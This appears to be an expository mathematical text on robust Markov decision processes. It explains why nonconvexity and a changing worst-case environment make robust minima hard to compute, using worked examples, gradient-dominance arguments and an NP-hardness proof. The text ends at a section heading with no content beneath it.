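# Robust Markov decision processes: why nonconvexity and policy-environment interaction make robust minima hard to reach

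## What a robust Markov decision process asks for, and what convexity would provide

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a series of decisions, in which each decision and chance together determine the next situation. Operations researchers developed it around 1950 for problems such as managing inventory, and it is the basis of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error. In the ordinary model, the probabilities of moving from one situation to another are known. In a robust Markov decision process, they are known only to lie in some set, and the goal is to find the rule for choosing actions that has the lowest cost under the worst probabilities in that set.

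A small example introduces the terms. Each morning a machine is in one of two *states*, working or broken. While it works, its owner has two *actions*: run it as it is, at no cost, or service it first, at a cost of 0.1. When it is broken, the only action is repair, and the lost day costs 1. A serviced machine is certain to work the next day, an unserviced one breaks with probability 0.1, and a repair succeeds overnight with probability 0.9. These probabilities of the next state, given the current state and action, make up the *environment*, written P (also called the "transition kernel"). A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. It is *stationary* if those probabilities depend only on the current state. A *discount factor* γ, here 0.9, multiplies a cost once for every day of delay, so later costs count for less.

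The *value function* V of a policy gives its expected discounted cost from each starting state. For the policy of always running the machine, V solves two equations:

V(working) = 0 + 0.9 × [0.9 × V(working) + 0.1 × V(broken)]

V(broken) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 × V(working) + 0.1 × V(broken)]

The solution is V(working) = 0.9 and V(broken) = 1.9. If the machine starts out broken, always running it costs 1.90 and always servicing it costs 1.99, so the owner should run it.

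We can also compute the same cost from the policy's *occupancy measure*, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. Always running puts 0.19 of the discounted time on repair and 0.81 on running, so the cost is 10 × (0.19 × 1 + 0.81 × 0) = 1.9, where 10 is 1/(1 − γ). The cost is linear in these frequencies. But the frequencies a policy can produce depend on the environment, so, as Grand-Clément explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), they lose most of their use once the transition probabilities are uncertain.

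Now suppose the owner does not know which alloy the machine's parts are made of. Soft parts break more easily but are also easier to repair. Let θ, from 0 to 0.2, measure softness. An unserviced machine breaks with probability θ, and a repair succeeds with probability 0.8 + θ. The figures above used θ = 0.1. The environments given by all possible values of θ form the *uncertainty set*, U.

| Policy (machine starts broken) | Hard parts, θ = 0 | θ = 0.1 | Soft parts, θ = 0.2 | Worst case |
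|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 1.22 | 1.90 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Always service | 2.10 | 1.99 | 1.90 | 2.10 |
| Run with probability 5/36, otherwise service | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

Of the two pure policies, running is better at the middle estimate but worse in the worst case. A mixture beats both, and at a mixing probability of 5/36 (about 14%) the alloy does not affect the result.

In general, write J(π, P) for the expected discounted cost of policy π in environment P. The robust problem is

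minimise over π the maximum over P ∈ U of J(π, P).

The inner maximum is the *worst-case cost* of π. The *robust minimum* is the lowest worst-case cost of any policy in the class considered, which is about 1.98 here.

### Why anyone poses the problem, and what "static" means

Most environments are estimated from finite data. A policy's cost depends on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, and Grand-Clément points out that a policy that does well under the average of the observed transitions may do badly under slightly different probabilities. One can instead draw a confidence region around the estimate, wider where observations are few, and use it as the uncertainty set. If the region contains the true environment with probability 95%, the robust policy's true cost is no higher than its computed worst case with at least that probability. The other common motive for robustness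 is that the dynamics may shift after a policy is tuned in a simulator or on last year's records. This guarantee covers the shift only if the new dynamics still lie in the set.

The formula fixes the order of moves. Someone picks the policy, then an imagined adversary who knows the policy picks one environment from U, and then the process starts. This is called the *static* problem because the environment never changes afterwards.

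In an example from Grand-Clément, with rewards converted to costs, one action leads from a start state to a good state and the other leads to a bad state that costs 1. Both states lead back to the start. There are two environments, which differ only in which action leads where. With γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy chooses between the actions with equal probability at every visit to the start, for an expected cost of about 2.4. A policy with memory can randomize only on the first visit and use the resulting state to identify the environment, which reduces the expected cost to 0.45. If the adversary could choose the environment afresh at every visit, the first observation would be no help, and randomizing every time would be best. So the robust minimum depends on the class of policies. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) states the problem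 for stationary policies only, and from here on "policy" means a stationary policy unless otherwise noted.

### Rectangular sets, and one that is not

*Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) laid the foundations for optimising against a set of possible data in convex problems, where constraints must hold for every value of the data in an uncertainty set. Satia and Lave published a forerunner for Markov decision processes in 1973, but the modern line of work starts with *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), a technical report that attached a set of possible next-state distributions to each state-action pair. Its main theorem is that the standard results of dynamic programming (solving a long decision problem by working backwards, one step at a time) still hold when the sets have a property called rectangularity. The journal version (Iyengar, 2005) came out in the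 same year as a paper by Nilim and El Ghaoui on the same model.

That model is now called *sa-rectangular*. The set is a product over state-action pairs, so the adversary can pick the worst distribution for each pair independently. Putting a separate error margin around each row of the estimated table gives such a set.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) loosened this to *s-rectangular* sets, which are products over states only and include every sa-rectangular set. The adversary still chooses separately for each state, but must choose for all the actions in a state together. If the machine had a fast and a slow setting and the data limited the total error across both, the set would be s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular.

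An *r-rectangular* set shares its uncertainty across states in a particular way. Each row of the table is a weighted average of r distributions called factors,

P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) w₁(s′) + … + φᵣ(s, a) wᵣ(s′),

where the weights φ are known, non-negative and sum to 1, and the adversary picks each factor wᵢ from its own set, independently of the other factors. With one factor per state-action pair this includes every sa-rectangular set. Neither of the two looser families contains the other, as Kitamura and colleagues note. Part of the appeal of factors is that they avoid some needless pessimism: *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) compared the two families on a numerical example and judged the r-rectangular model less conservative. Hybrids exist too. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines sets that are s-rectangular on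 some states and r-rectangular on the rest.

The machine with the unknown alloy belongs to none of the three families. One parameter governs two states, so the adversary cannot make the parts soft while the machine runs and hard while it is under repair. This rules out a product over states, and therefore a product over pairs. The set is not r-rectangular either. The probability that the machine is broken tomorrow is θ after running and 0.2 − θ after a repair, so the two always sum to 0.2. In an r-rectangular set, both would be averages, with non-negative weights, of factors that vary independently. Raising one factor's probability of "broken" would then raise the sum if that factor had positive weight in either average. The sum could stay at 0.2 only if the probability of "broken" were fixed for every such factor, but then θ could not vary.

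This depends on the opposite signs. If a damp season gave the machine the same unknown chance of being broken tomorrow whether it was run or repaired today, one uncertain factor would describe both rows and the set would be r-rectangular.

Ignoring the link and enlarging the set until it is rectangular raises the cost the owner can guarantee in the example. The enlarged set allows soft parts in the working state and hard parts in the broken one, so always running would cost 2.80 instead of 2.37. The best policy would then be to service every day, which guarantees 2.10, whereas keeping the link allows 1.98. The link helps the owner because it stops the adversary from choosing the worst parts for each state separately. Grand-Clément gives a starker example, in which the worst value of a shared parameter is 1 from one state and 0 from another, and no single policy is best for every starting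 distribution.

### Three guarantees of a convex-concave problem

A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph, and concave if the segment never rises above it. Suppose one player chooses x to minimise a cost f(x, y) and another chooses y to maximise it, each from a closed, bounded and convex set. If f is convex in x and concave in y, three properties make the minimiser's problem manageable.

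Convexity would first make every local minimum of the worst case global. The worst case over y is a maximum of convex functions, so it is convex too, and moving in a straight line from any point towards a lower one decreases it immediately. For example, if f(x, y) = xy and both variables are between −1 and 1, the worst case is |x|, which has a kink at its only local minimum, x = 0. The function x(1.1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1 is not convex. It is 0 at the left end and 0.1 at the right end, with a hump between them, so a search that starts near the right end and only goes downhill stops at 0.1.

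Convexity also helps when the players' choices never settle, because their average choices can still approach a solution. Suppose the players on xy, one choosing x to minimize it and the other choosing y to maximize it, take turns responding to each other's last move. From (1, 1) they go to (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and back to (1, 1), repeating this cycle forever. None of these pairs is a solution, but their average, (0, 0), is. The general result uses *regret*, the amount by which a sequence of choices did worse than the best single choice in hindsight. Suppose that after T rounds the players' regrets are R₁ and R₂, their average choices are x̄ and ȳ, and the average value of f is v. Because f is convex in x, f(x̄, y) is at most the average of f(xₜ, y) over the T rounds for any y, which is at most v + R₂/T. Similarly, because f is concave in y, f(x, ȳ) is at least v − R₁/T for any x. So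 neither player can gain more than (R₁ + R₂)/T by leaving the average pair, and this bound approaches zero if regret grows more slowly than T.

The argument needs convexity to bound the loss of the average choice by the average loss. This bound fails by the largest possible amount for the loss 4x(1 − x) on [0, 1]. A learner who alternates between 0 and 1 always has a loss of 0, the minimum, while the average choice, 1/2, has a loss of 1, the maximum.

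The last guarantee is that the order of moves does not affect the value. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the maximum over y of the minimum over x is at most the minimum over x of the maximum over y. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, in Sion's form, makes the two equal for convex-concave functions. For xy, both are 0. The theorem does not cover (x − y)², which is convex in y rather than concave. With x and y between 0 and 1, a minimiser who moves second can reach 0, while one who moves first can guarantee only 1/4. For robust decision problems, equality means that there is a policy and an environment that are *best responses* to each other, meaning that each is optimal for its player while the other stays fixed. A robust policy would then also be an ordinary optimal policy for one particular bad environment.

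The cost J(π, P) is not convex-concave. Grand-Clément notes that it also fails the weaker conditions in Sion's theorem, so the minimum and maximum can be exchanged only when some other structure allows it, as rectangularity can through dynamic programming. There are two separate obstacles. First, J is not convex in the policy, even in a single environment, because the probability of reaching a later state involves products of the action probabilities at earlier states. Second, the worst environment changes with the policy. For example, hard parts are worst for an owner who always services, while soft parts are worst for one who always runs.

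The machine problem has both obstacles, but neither makes its robust minimum hard to reach. As the probability of running rises from 0, the worst-case cost falls linearly to 1.98 at 5/36. There the worst alloy switches from hard to soft, and the cost then rises along a concave curve. The worst-case cost is therefore nonconvex, but it has only one local minimum. The order of moves also doesn't matter, because running and servicing both cost 1.98 at θ ≈ 0.114, so an adversary who had to move first could still force the owner to incur at least that cost.

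Neither nonconvexity nor a changing worst case seems to be an insurmountable obstacle by itself. In a single known environment, a property called gradient dominance still makes every local minimum global, provided the process can start in any state. A convex problem can also stay convex when the worst case changes, as |x| shows: it is the larger of x and −x, and which one is larger switches at zero. The effect of combining a nonconvex cost with a changing worst case is less clear. One of the three guarantees may fail while the others hold, so each has to be tested under nonconvexity alone, under a changing worst case alone, and under both.

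## Nonconvexity in a single known environment

If the machine's owner knows the transition probabilities exactly, there is no adversary and the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. Its cost is still not a convex function of the policy, so this case isolates the first obstacle.

Let μ be the probability distribution of the starting state. A policy π turns the decision process into a plain random chain of states. The chain moves from s to s′ with probability P_π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(s′|s, a), and the average cost in state s is c_π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) c(s, a). Adding up the days gives

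J(π, P) = μᵀ(c_π + γP_π c_π + γ²P_π² c_π + …) = μᵀ(I − γP_π)⁻¹ c_π,

where I is the identity matrix. Both P_π and c_π are linear in the policy, but the powers of P_π are not. The term with γᵗ multiplies together the probabilities of t + 1 successive actions.

The expected cost of a policy can be nonconvex with only two decisions. Suppose a driver turns onto a side road with probability x and otherwise stays on the main road, which is free. The side road leads to a second junction, where the driver crosses a toll bridge with probability y and otherwise takes a free lane. A toll of 1/γ, discounted to the start of the trip, is 1, so the expected cost is xy. The policies (x, y) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) both cost 0, but the policy halfway between them, (1/2, 1/2), costs 1/4, whereas a convex function would be at most 0 there. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues,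 2019) uses the same product with a reward in place of the toll.

### From the gradient to the best policy

The function xy has no bad local minimum, since lowering x or y reduces the cost wherever it is positive. A similar result holds for every known environment, and the proof needs only two facts about how the cost changes with the policy.

Write Q(s, a) for the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state s once and following π afterwards:

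Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′), summed over the next states s′.

Let d(s) be the share of discounted time that π spends in state s, which is the occupancy measure summed over actions. The *policy gradient theorem* gives the slope of the cost in each action probability:

∂J/∂π(a|s) = d(s) Q(s, a) / (1 − γ).

It follows from differentiating V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a). One part of the result is Q(s, a), and the other is the change in V at the next state, which can be expanded in the same way. Repeating this expansion multiplies Q(s, a) by the discounted number of visits to s. For the driver, the discounted number of visits to the second junction is γx, and the bridge costs 1/γ more than the free lane. Their product is x, the derivative of xy with respect to y.

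The gradient describes only small changes. The *performance difference lemma*, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, gives the exact effect of a change of any size. If π′ is another policy and d′ is its share of time in each state, then

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d′(s) Σₐ [π′(a|s) − π(a|s)] Q(s, a).

Xiao (2022) gives a short proof in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*. Let u(s) be the inner sum, the effect of switching to π′ for one day only. The values of the two policies then satisfy V′ − V = u + γP_π′(V′ − V), because the rest of the difference arises from the next state onwards. Solving this gives V′ − V = (I − γP_π′)⁻¹u, where the entries of the inverse matrix are the discounted visits under π′.

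The first-order estimate from the gradient is the same formula with d in place of d′. The estimate therefore uses the right saving in each state but weights it by the old policy's discounted time there instead of the new policy's. For the machine with θ = 0.1, an owner who always services might consider always running. Running for just one day saves 0.011 in the working state. The old policy spends 89% of its discounted time there, so the gradient estimate of the total saving is 0.098. The new policy spends only 81% there, so the true saving is 0.089.

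Gradient dominance follows from bounding the mismatch between the two weightings. Let π⋆ be an optimal policy, with time shares d⋆, and let g(s) be the largest value of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the actions. This is the most that a one-day change of action can save in state s, and it is never negative, because V(s) is an average of the Q(s, a). Then

J(π) − J(π⋆) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d⋆(s) Σₐ π⋆(a|s) [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

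≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d⋆(s) g(s)

≤ maxₛ [d⋆(s)/d(s)] × 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d(s) g(s).

By the policy gradient theorem, the last sum divided by 1 − γ is exactly the largest first-order improvement available from π. Call it G(π). A policy can achieve it by putting all its probability on the best action in each state, since the choices in different states do not constrain each other. The ratio in front is also easy to bound. No share d⋆(s) exceeds 1, and d(s) is at least (1 − γ)μ(s), because the first day alone contributes that much. Therefore

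J(π) − J(π⋆) ≤ G(π) / ((1 − γ) min μ),

where min μ is the smallest starting probability of any state. At a local minimum G(π) is 0, so the policy is optimal.

For γ = 0.9 and min μ = 0.1, the constant is 1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 100. If no policy change reduces the total cost by more than 0.001 to first order, the policy's total cost is at most 0.1 above the minimum, where total costs range from 0 to 10. The true factor can be far smaller. In the machine example above, it was 0.089/0.098, or about 0.9.

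### Why the starting distribution must cover every state

Suppose the main road now costs 1/2, so the driver's expected cost is xy + (1 − x)/2. The best policy is to take the side road and then the free lane, which costs nothing. A driver who never takes the side road, but would always cross the bridge if she did, has a cost of 1/2. Taking the side road slightly more often would raise her cost, because she would then pay the toll. Changing her plan for the second junction has no effect, because she never gets there. Her policy is therefore a local minimum but not a global one, even in a single known environment.

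The dominance bound does not apply here, because no trip starts at the second junction, so min μ is 0. If 1% of trips started there, crossing the bridge less often would always reduce the cost. Gradient descent would lower y, and once y fell below 1/2, the side road would become the better choice.

Poor coverage can also stall gradient methods without creating an exact local minimum. Agarwal and colleagues studied a chain of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end, where one of four actions moves forward and the others move back. If the policy moves forward with probability below 1/4 in every state, it hardly ever reaches the reward, and for long chains the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4). With H = 600, that is less than 10⁻⁷¹, although the policy's return is at least 75 below the best possible. Many of the higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature to escape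 flat regions do not help either. This weakness affects methods that look for a small gradient, but algorithms that explore systematically solve the chain efficiently.

The starting distribution used to compute the gradient can differ from the real one. A designer with a simulator can often start runs in every state, and the resulting policy will still be close to optimal for the real starting distribution. This works because a known environment always has a single policy that is optimal from every starting state, whereas a robust problem may not.

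### How fast gradient descent gets there

*Projected gradient descent* takes a step against the gradient and then moves to the nearest valid policy. To choose the step size, one needs to know how quickly the gradient can change. For costs between 0 and 1 and A actions, Agarwal and colleagues proved that

‖∇J(π) − ∇J(π′)‖ ≤ 2γA/(1 − γ)³ × ‖π − π′‖.

With two actions and γ = 0.9 this smoothness constant is 3,600, so the safe step size is 1/3,600.

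This bound requires discounting. Consider a state where one action stays put at cost 0 and another ends the process at cost 1, and let p be the probability of choosing the second action at each step. Without discounting, the expected total cost is 0 at p = 0 and 1 for any p > 0, so it jumps at zero. With γ = 0.9, the expected cost is p/(0.1 + 0.9p), which is steep near zero but continuous. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) deals with the jumps by keeping policies away from the boundary of the policy set.

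Smoothness and dominance together give a convergence rate. Let δ be the gap between the current cost and the optimum. By smoothness, each step lowers the cost by an amount proportional to the square of the projected gradient. By dominance, the projected gradient is at least proportional to the gap that remains after the step. Each step therefore reduces the gap by at least a constant times δ², and after k steps the gap is of order 1/k. Xiao proved this rate, improving on the 1/√k rate of Agarwal and colleagues.

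The table gives the number of updates, constants included, that suffice for an error of at most ε. Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and m is the largest ratio d⋆(s)/μ(s). The last column uses two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, m = 10 and ε = 0.1.

| Method | Sufficient updates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, 2019 bound | 64γSA m² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) | 2.3 trillion |
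| Projected gradient descent, 2022 bound | 128SA m² / ((1 − γ)⁵ε) | 51 billion |
| Policy mirror descent, large constant step | 2 / ((1 − γ)²ε) | 2,000 |
| Policy mirror descent, growing steps | m/(1 − γ) × log(2/((1 − γ)ε)) | 530 |

*Policy mirror descent* is a family of methods that follow Q(s, a) in each state instead of the gradient. This removes the factor d(s), so the policy changes as readily in states it rarely visits as in those it visits often. Xiao proved both bounds for the family and found that the last one only requires dividing the step size by γ after every update. None of these methods makes the cost convex. The bounds drop from trillions of updates to hundreds because the steps are scaled differently and the proofs are sharper. The larger numbers are worst-case bounds and a poor guide to typical running times.

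### The linear programme behind the curved surface

The performance difference lemma shows that local minima are global, but a change of variables makes the reason easier to see. Instead of the policy, take the occupancy measure d(s, a) as the unknown. The time spent in each state must equal the time that flows into it:

Σₐ d(s′, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) d(s, a), summed over all pairs (s, a), for every state s′.

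These constraints are linear, like the cost Σ d(s, a) c(s, a)/(1 − γ). Minimising it over non-negative d is a linear programme with one variable per state-action pair and one equation per state. Grand-Clément shows that every solution of the constraints corresponds to a stationary policy, which we recover by dividing:

π(a|s) = d(s, a) / Σ_b d(s, b).

If the policy never visits s, the choice of action there makes no difference. The corners of the feasible set are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, so a known environment always has a deterministic optimal policy.

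For the machine with θ = 0.1, the feasible set is a line segment. At one end the owner always runs the machine, and at the other the owner always services it. The policy at the midpoint spends 40.5% of the discounted time running the machine and 44.5% servicing it, so it runs the machine on about 48% of working days rather than half. The nonconvexity comes from this distortion between the policy's action probabilities and the discounted time spent on each action.

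If a policy visits every state but is not optimal, the cost falls steadily along the straight line from its occupancy measure to that of an optimal policy. Dividing as above turns this line into a continuous path of policies, so there are policies with lower cost arbitrarily close to the original, which therefore cannot be a local minimum. For the driver stuck on the main road, the path is not continuous. The slightest move along the line sends some traffic to the second junction, all of it into the free lane, so y jumps from 1 to 0.

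Occupancy measures also make averaging work, which is the second thing convexity would have provided. Suppose the main road is free again. Averaging the driver's two costless policies, (1, 0) and (0, 1), gave a policy that costs 1/4. If we average their occupancy measures instead, half the trips use the side road, and all of those take the free lane. The policy recovered from this average is (1/2, 0), which costs nothing.

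### Uncertain costs with known dynamics

Now suppose the owner knows the transition probabilities but not the costs, and an adversary picks the table of costs c from a set C. The flow constraints don't change, but the worst-case cost becomes the maximum over c in C of Σ d(s, a) c(s, a)/(1 − γ), which is convex in d because it is a maximum of linear functions of d. The straight-line argument still works, since a convex function starts decreasing immediately along the line from any point to a lower one.

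*Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2024) works this out for errors that share one budget across the whole table, which makes the set non-rectangular. If the squares of the cost errors may sum to at most α², the worst case adds α‖d‖/(1 − γ) to the expected cost, where ‖d‖ is the Euclidean length of the occupancy measure. The adversary puts the largest errors on the state-action pairs that the policy visits most, so a robust policy spreads its visits. With α = 0.1 and θ = 0.1, the worst-case cost is 2.73 for always running the machine and 2.89 for always servicing it, but only 2.56 for running it half the time.

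Gadot and colleagues also proved that stationary policies suffice when C is convex and compact, and that the order of moves does not matter. That restores the third guarantee, because the cost is linear in d and linear in c. The usual robust dynamic programming still fails because it solves the problem for a larger, rectangular set, so they used a policy gradient method instead.

A *convex Markov decision process* generalises this by minimising any convex function f of the occupancy measure in a fixed environment. Examples include imitating an expert's visits and exploring as evenly as possible. Kitamura and colleagues show that these problems can be rewritten as cost-robust problems. A convex function is the maximum of its tangent planes, and each plane has the form Σ g(s, a) d(s, a) − k for some slopes g and constant k. Because the entries of d sum to 1, we can subtract k from every slope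 and read g − k as a table of costs. The adversary therefore chooses costs by choosing a tangent plane. With full coverage, the worst-case cost in all these problems still satisfies gradient dominance with the same constant as before.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that nonconvexity is "not the fundamental challenge" for the usual policy gradient methods, and that these methods reach poor policies because they explore too little. Even when the costs are uncertain, every local minimum is global if the starting distribution covers every state, although the cost is nonconvex in the policy and the worst table of costs changes with the policy. The argument relies on each policy having one occupancy measure, whatever costs the adversary picks, which is no longer true when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

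## Finding the worst environment for a fixed policy

When the transition probabilities are uncertain, evaluating a fixed policy π is itself an optimisation problem. *Robust policy evaluation* means maximising the policy's cost J(π, P) over the environments P in U. As *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* points out, gradient methods for robust problems solve this as a subroutine, because they need a worst environment before they can compute a gradient.

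For a fixed policy, the cost is not concave in P. As with the policy, this is because the probability of reaching a later state is a product of earlier transition probabilities. It can happen even when there are no decisions to make. Suppose a shipment travels by sea or by land with equal probability. The ship sinks if two storms hit it in a row, each with probability θ, at a discounted cost of 2. The truck overheats if there are two hot days in a row, each with probability 1 − θ, at a discounted cost of 1. The expected cost is θ² + (1 − θ)²/2, so the worst climate is θ = 1, where the cost is 1. But an adversary who starts below θ = 1/3 and makes only small changes that raise the cost ends up at θ = 0, where the cost is 1/2.

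The difficulty arises because θ governs several states at once. If the adversary could set the two storm probabilities and the two heat probabilities separately, raising any of them would never lower the cost, so setting all four to 1 would give the maximum, 1.5.

### A decision process for the adversary

Suppose U is s-rectangular. Grand-Clément turns the search for the worst environment into an "adversarial MDP", which has the same states as the original. In state s, the adversary's action is to pick one table P_s of next-state probabilities from those that U allows there. The process then incurs the policy's average cost c_π(s) and moves to s′ with probability Σₐ π(a|s) P_s(s′|a). A deterministic stationary policy for the adversary is one table per state. Because U is a product over states, every such combination is an environment in U. Robust evaluation is therefore an ordinary Markov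 decision process with known dynamics, except that the player maximises. The worst-case value function solves

V(s) = max over P_s of Σₐ π(a|s) [c(s, a) + γ Σ P_s(s′|a) V(s′)], summed over the next states s′.

If we start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ. A single environment is worst from every starting state, just as a single policy is best from every starting state when the environment is known. These results hold even if U is not convex.

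The owner always runs the machine, and the enlarged set allows the parts to be soft in one state and hard in the other. If θ = 0.1 in both states, V(working) = 0.9 and V(broken) = 1.9. Being broken costs more, so the adversary makes "broken tomorrow" as likely as possible in each state by choosing soft parts while the machine runs and hard parts during repair. The values rise to 1.8 and 2.8. Being broken still costs more, so the adversary keeps the same choice, and 2.8 is the worst-case cost from the broken state.

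The same idea works for r-rectangular sets if we add an intermediate state for each factor. From state s, the process moves to factor i with probability Σₐ π(a|s) φᵢ(s, a), and there the adversary picks the distribution wᵢ of the next state. Each factor has its own set of allowed distributions, so again the adversary's choice for one doesn't restrict its choices for the others.

How fast an exact answer can be computed depends on the shape of the sets. Asadi (2026) studied sa-rectangular sets that bound the L_p distance from an estimate in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets*. Policy iteration is strongly polynomial for L₁ (the sum of the absolute errors) and L∞ (the largest error), meaning the number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on the size of the numbers in the problem. Asadi proved hardness results for integer p strictly between 1 and ∞. Repeatedly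 applying the equation above still approximates the answer in those cases, so the hardness presumably concerns exact answers or discount factors very close to 1. A strongly polynomial algorithm for the general model in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) would also settle the longstanding open question of whether linear programming has one.

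### Why the policy's half is easier

Policy and environment play nearly symmetric roles in the formula for J. The cost depends on them through P_π and c_π, and P_π is linear in π for fixed P and in P for fixed π. Yet optimising the policy for a fixed environment is easy, while optimising the environment for a fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément attributes the difference to the feasible sets. The set of stationary policies is always a product over states, because a policy's action probabilities are chosen separately in each state, whereas an uncertainty set has this structure only if the modeller imposes it.

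Linking the policy's choices across states causes the same problem. Suppose the side road costs the driver 0.1, so the expected cost is xy + 0.1x, and a rule requires the two probabilities to satisfy y = 1 − x. The cost becomes x(1.1 − x), the earlier example of a function whose local minimum at x = 1 is not global. Without the rule, a driver at x = 1 and y = 0 could lower the cost immediately by taking the side road less often.

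A change of variables makes the environment's problem a linear programme when the two states have separate limits, but not when their breakdown probabilities are linked. For the owner who always runs the machine, let w and b be the shares of discounted time in which it is working and broken, u the share in which it is working today but broken tomorrow, and v the share in which it is broken on both days. If the machine starts out broken, then w + b = 1 and b = 0.1 + 0.9(u + v), and the cost is 10b. With separate limits, the constraints are 0 ≤ u ≤ 0.2w and 0 ≤ v ≤ 0.2b. The cost and constraints are all linear, and the maximum cost is again 2.8. With a single alloy, the two breakdown probabilities must also sum to 0.2, so u/w + v/b = 0.2. This equation involves ratios and is not linear, so the problem is no longer a linear programme.

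The equation for V also fails. It uses the worst parts for each state separately, so solving it gives the cost for the enlarged set instead of the true worst-case cost.

### Finding a Hamiltonian cycle by evaluating a policy

Links between states can make evaluation NP-hard, meaning a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Grand-Clément proves this using *Hamiltonian cycles*, adapting a proof from Goh and coauthors. A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route along a graph's arrows that visits every vertex exactly once, and deciding whether a graph has one is a standard NP-hard problem.

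Each of the n vertices becomes a state with a single action, so only one policy exists. The process can move only along arrows. The probabilities out of each state sum to 1, but the probabilities into each state must also sum to 1, which links the transition probabilities of different states. The reward is 1 in the start state s₀ and 0 elsewhere. The adversary minimises the total reward, so it delays the return to s₀ as long as possible.

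Let τ be the number of steps until the first return. Successive return times are independent and have the same distribution, so the expected total reward is

1 + E[γ^τ] + E[γ^τ]² + … = 1/(1 − E[γ^τ]).

Because γᵗ is a convex function of t, E[γ^τ] is at least γ^(E[τ]), with equality only if τ is constant. The condition on incoming probabilities makes the process spend equal long-run time in every state it can reach from s₀, so E[τ] is the number of those states, which is at most n. The reward is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ).

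If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, the adversary reaches this bound by following it. Conversely, suppose some environment reaches the bound. Then the process always returns to s₀ after exactly n steps. Any table with these row and column sums is a weighted average of permutation tables, in which each state has exactly one successor and one predecessor (Birkhoff's theorem). These permutations use only arrows of the graph, and each consists of separate cycles. If the cycle through s₀ in any of them had fewer than n steps, the process would sometimes follow it and return early. So the cycle passes through all n states and is a Hamiltonian cycle of the graph.

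With four states and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1/(1 − 0.9⁴), about 2.91, and four states in a ring attain it. A row of four states, with arrows in both directions between neighbours and an arrow from each end state back to itself, has no Hamiltonian cycle. The row and column sums of its transition matrix leave one free number a: moves between the first two states and between the last two have probability a, and moves between the middle two have probability 1 − a. If s₀ is the first state, the reward is 10 at a = 0 and 5.26 at a = 1, and its minimum is about 3.87, near a = 0.66. At this minimum, the mean return time is four steps, as in the ring, but the actual return time varies, which keeps the reward above 2.91. If the cost is 1 in every state except s₀, where it is 0, the worst-case cost is 10 minus the lowest reward, or 7.09 for the ring and 6.13 for the row.

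This proof needs very precise evaluation when the graph is large. For 100 states and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1.00003, while the reward can never be below 1. Kitamura and colleagues cite the original theorem, by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), for the stronger result that approximate evaluation is also hard. The theorem holds even when U is a convex polyhedron. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes its construction, which again has a single action. Linear constraints tie together n unknown numbers between 0 and 1, and a very large reward helps to round them to 0 or 1. Evaluating the policy then amounts to deciding whether a set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy all the constraints.

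Not every link between states makes evaluation this hard. The construction needs many constraints, and *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* notes that it does not cover sets with one overall error budget. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that a policy can be evaluated in polynomial time under L₁ budgets of this kind.

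### Equally bad environments that disagree about the states

A policy may have several worst environments. They give the same total cost by definition, but Grand-Clément shows that they can give different values in individual states. In his example, with rewards converted to costs and shifted so that none is negative, the policy always moves from the start to a state that costs 1/2 per step forever. A second state, never visited under this policy, leads with probability 1/4 + p/2 to a state that costs 2 per step forever, and otherwise to one that costs nothing. The adversary chooses p between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the total cost is 4.5 for every p, while the value of the unvisited state ranges from 4.5 to 13.5.

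Worst environments can also differ at states that the policy does visit. If the machine's owner runs it with probability 5/36, the cost from the broken state is 1.98 whatever the alloy, so every alloy is a worst environment. But V(working) is 0.86 with hard parts and 1.08 with soft ones. The owner's best action also depends on the alloy. Running the machine for a day saves the 0.1 service fee with either alloy, but it carries no risk with hard parts and adds about 0.16 in expected repair costs with soft ones.

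This cannot happen with rectangular sets if the process can start in any state. One environment then has the highest value in every state, so any other environment with the same weighted total must have the same value in each state. Kitamura and colleagues use this argument for r-rectangular sets.

### Searching non-rectangular sets anyway

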